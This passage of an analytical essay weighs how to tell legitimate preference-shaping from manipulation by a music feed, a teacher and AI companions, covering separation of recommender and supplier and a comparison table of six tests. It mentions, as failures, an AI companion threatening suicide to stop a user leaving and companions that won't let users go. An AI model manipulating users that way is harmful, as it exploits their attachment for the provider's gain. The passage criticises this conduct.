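The word "manipulate" raises the same difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes of values from illegitimate ones, and they leave the final standards for society to decide. A reader who likes AI companions and a reader who dislikes them might judge the same tender conversation differently. It is also unclear which standards apply to a music feed, since it might be a kind of radio station, record shop or teacher. Still, people can agree about many cases without a complete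 theory. For example, a companion that threatens suicide to stop someone from leaving fails as a companion on any reasonable view.

### Separating the suppliers

The last option is to change who gets paid. Suppose the listener's service earns 3p an hour more from its own tracks than from albums, because it pays no royalties on them. If her new tastes move 400 hours of listening a year from albums to those tracks, the service earns an extra £12. A million listeners like her would bring in an extra £12 million a year, and the service could afford to spend some of that on shaping their tastes.

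If one firm recommended music for a fixed fee and other firms made it, the recommender would earn nothing extra by moving listeners' tastes towards particular music. A tester can check this by asking how much the income of whoever shapes tastes would change if those tastes moved towards particular goods. The change should be close to zero. Separating the two roles removes much of the motive to make people easier to please and then sell them something cheaper or charge them more. It also helps to keep outside goods available for the other tests, but it doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

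A rule against joint supply would cover some harmless suppliers. A teacher who writes pieces for her pupils and sells them the scores supplies both the taste and the goods, as does the noodle shop. Such a rule could also hurt listeners, because a service that knows a listener's tastes well may be best able to make the forty-minute album she wants. It seems reasonable to exempt suppliers whose customers can easily go elsewhere, and to apply the rule only to those with a lot of influence over customers who can't.

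Users can also be harmed when the recommender and the supplier are separate firms. A recommender with no stake in any record company might narrow people's tastes by accident, and one paid by the hour of listening would profit if users developed a taste for endless background music. Commissions or shared owners could also quietly rejoin the two businesses. Good intentions don't fully protect users either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even AI developers with a stated social mission face market incentives, because they need to raise money.

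AI companions are the hardest case for separating a good from what shapes the taste for it, because the same conversation is both the good and the main influence. The nearest substitute is to separate the firm's income from the user's attachment, for instance by charging a fixed price however many hours she talks. The firm would still have a reason to keep her subscribed. A health service that paid for a companion only while a patient needed it would have less reason to prolong the relationship.

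### A teacher, a feed and a companion

The table applies the six approaches to the music pupil's teacher, the listener's feed and a companion assistant. The teacher and feed results use the invented scores from earlier, and the companion results draw on the available studies.

| | Music teacher | Generated-music feed | Companion assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside goods | Passes. Pop stays at 6 and quartets rise from 2 to 7. | Fails. Albums fall from 6 to 3. | Unknown. Affirming assistants slightly lowered satisfaction with social life in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, but they were not companions. |
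| Follow-up after leaving | Passes if the pupil still enjoys music without lessons, even if she misses them. | Depends on whether albums recover once the tracks stop. | Mixed. Five of the seven people in Chen and Hiniker's study who broke up with a companion went back, for different reasons. |
| Advance consent | Passes if she asked for lessons. Parents may have to decide for a young child. | Fails. Nobody asked the listener. | Doubtful. Choosing a companion isn't the same as agreeing to lose interest in human partners. |
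| Limit on influence | May fail if the baseline is no lessons, but probably passes if it is another good teacher. | May pass, because the listener's tastes moved less than the pupil's on one measure. | Depends on whether the baseline is a friend, another app or nobody. |
| Health, skills and role | Passes. The pupil gains a skill. | Probably finds little, unless it measures her ability to follow long pieces. | Over a month, warmth made no detectable difference to health in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A companion that won't let users leave fails by the standards of its role. |
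| Separate suppliers | Passes. Other people wrote and recorded the music. | Fails. One firm shapes her tastes and profits from its own tracks. | Fails in most commercial forms, though a fixed price would weaken the motive. |
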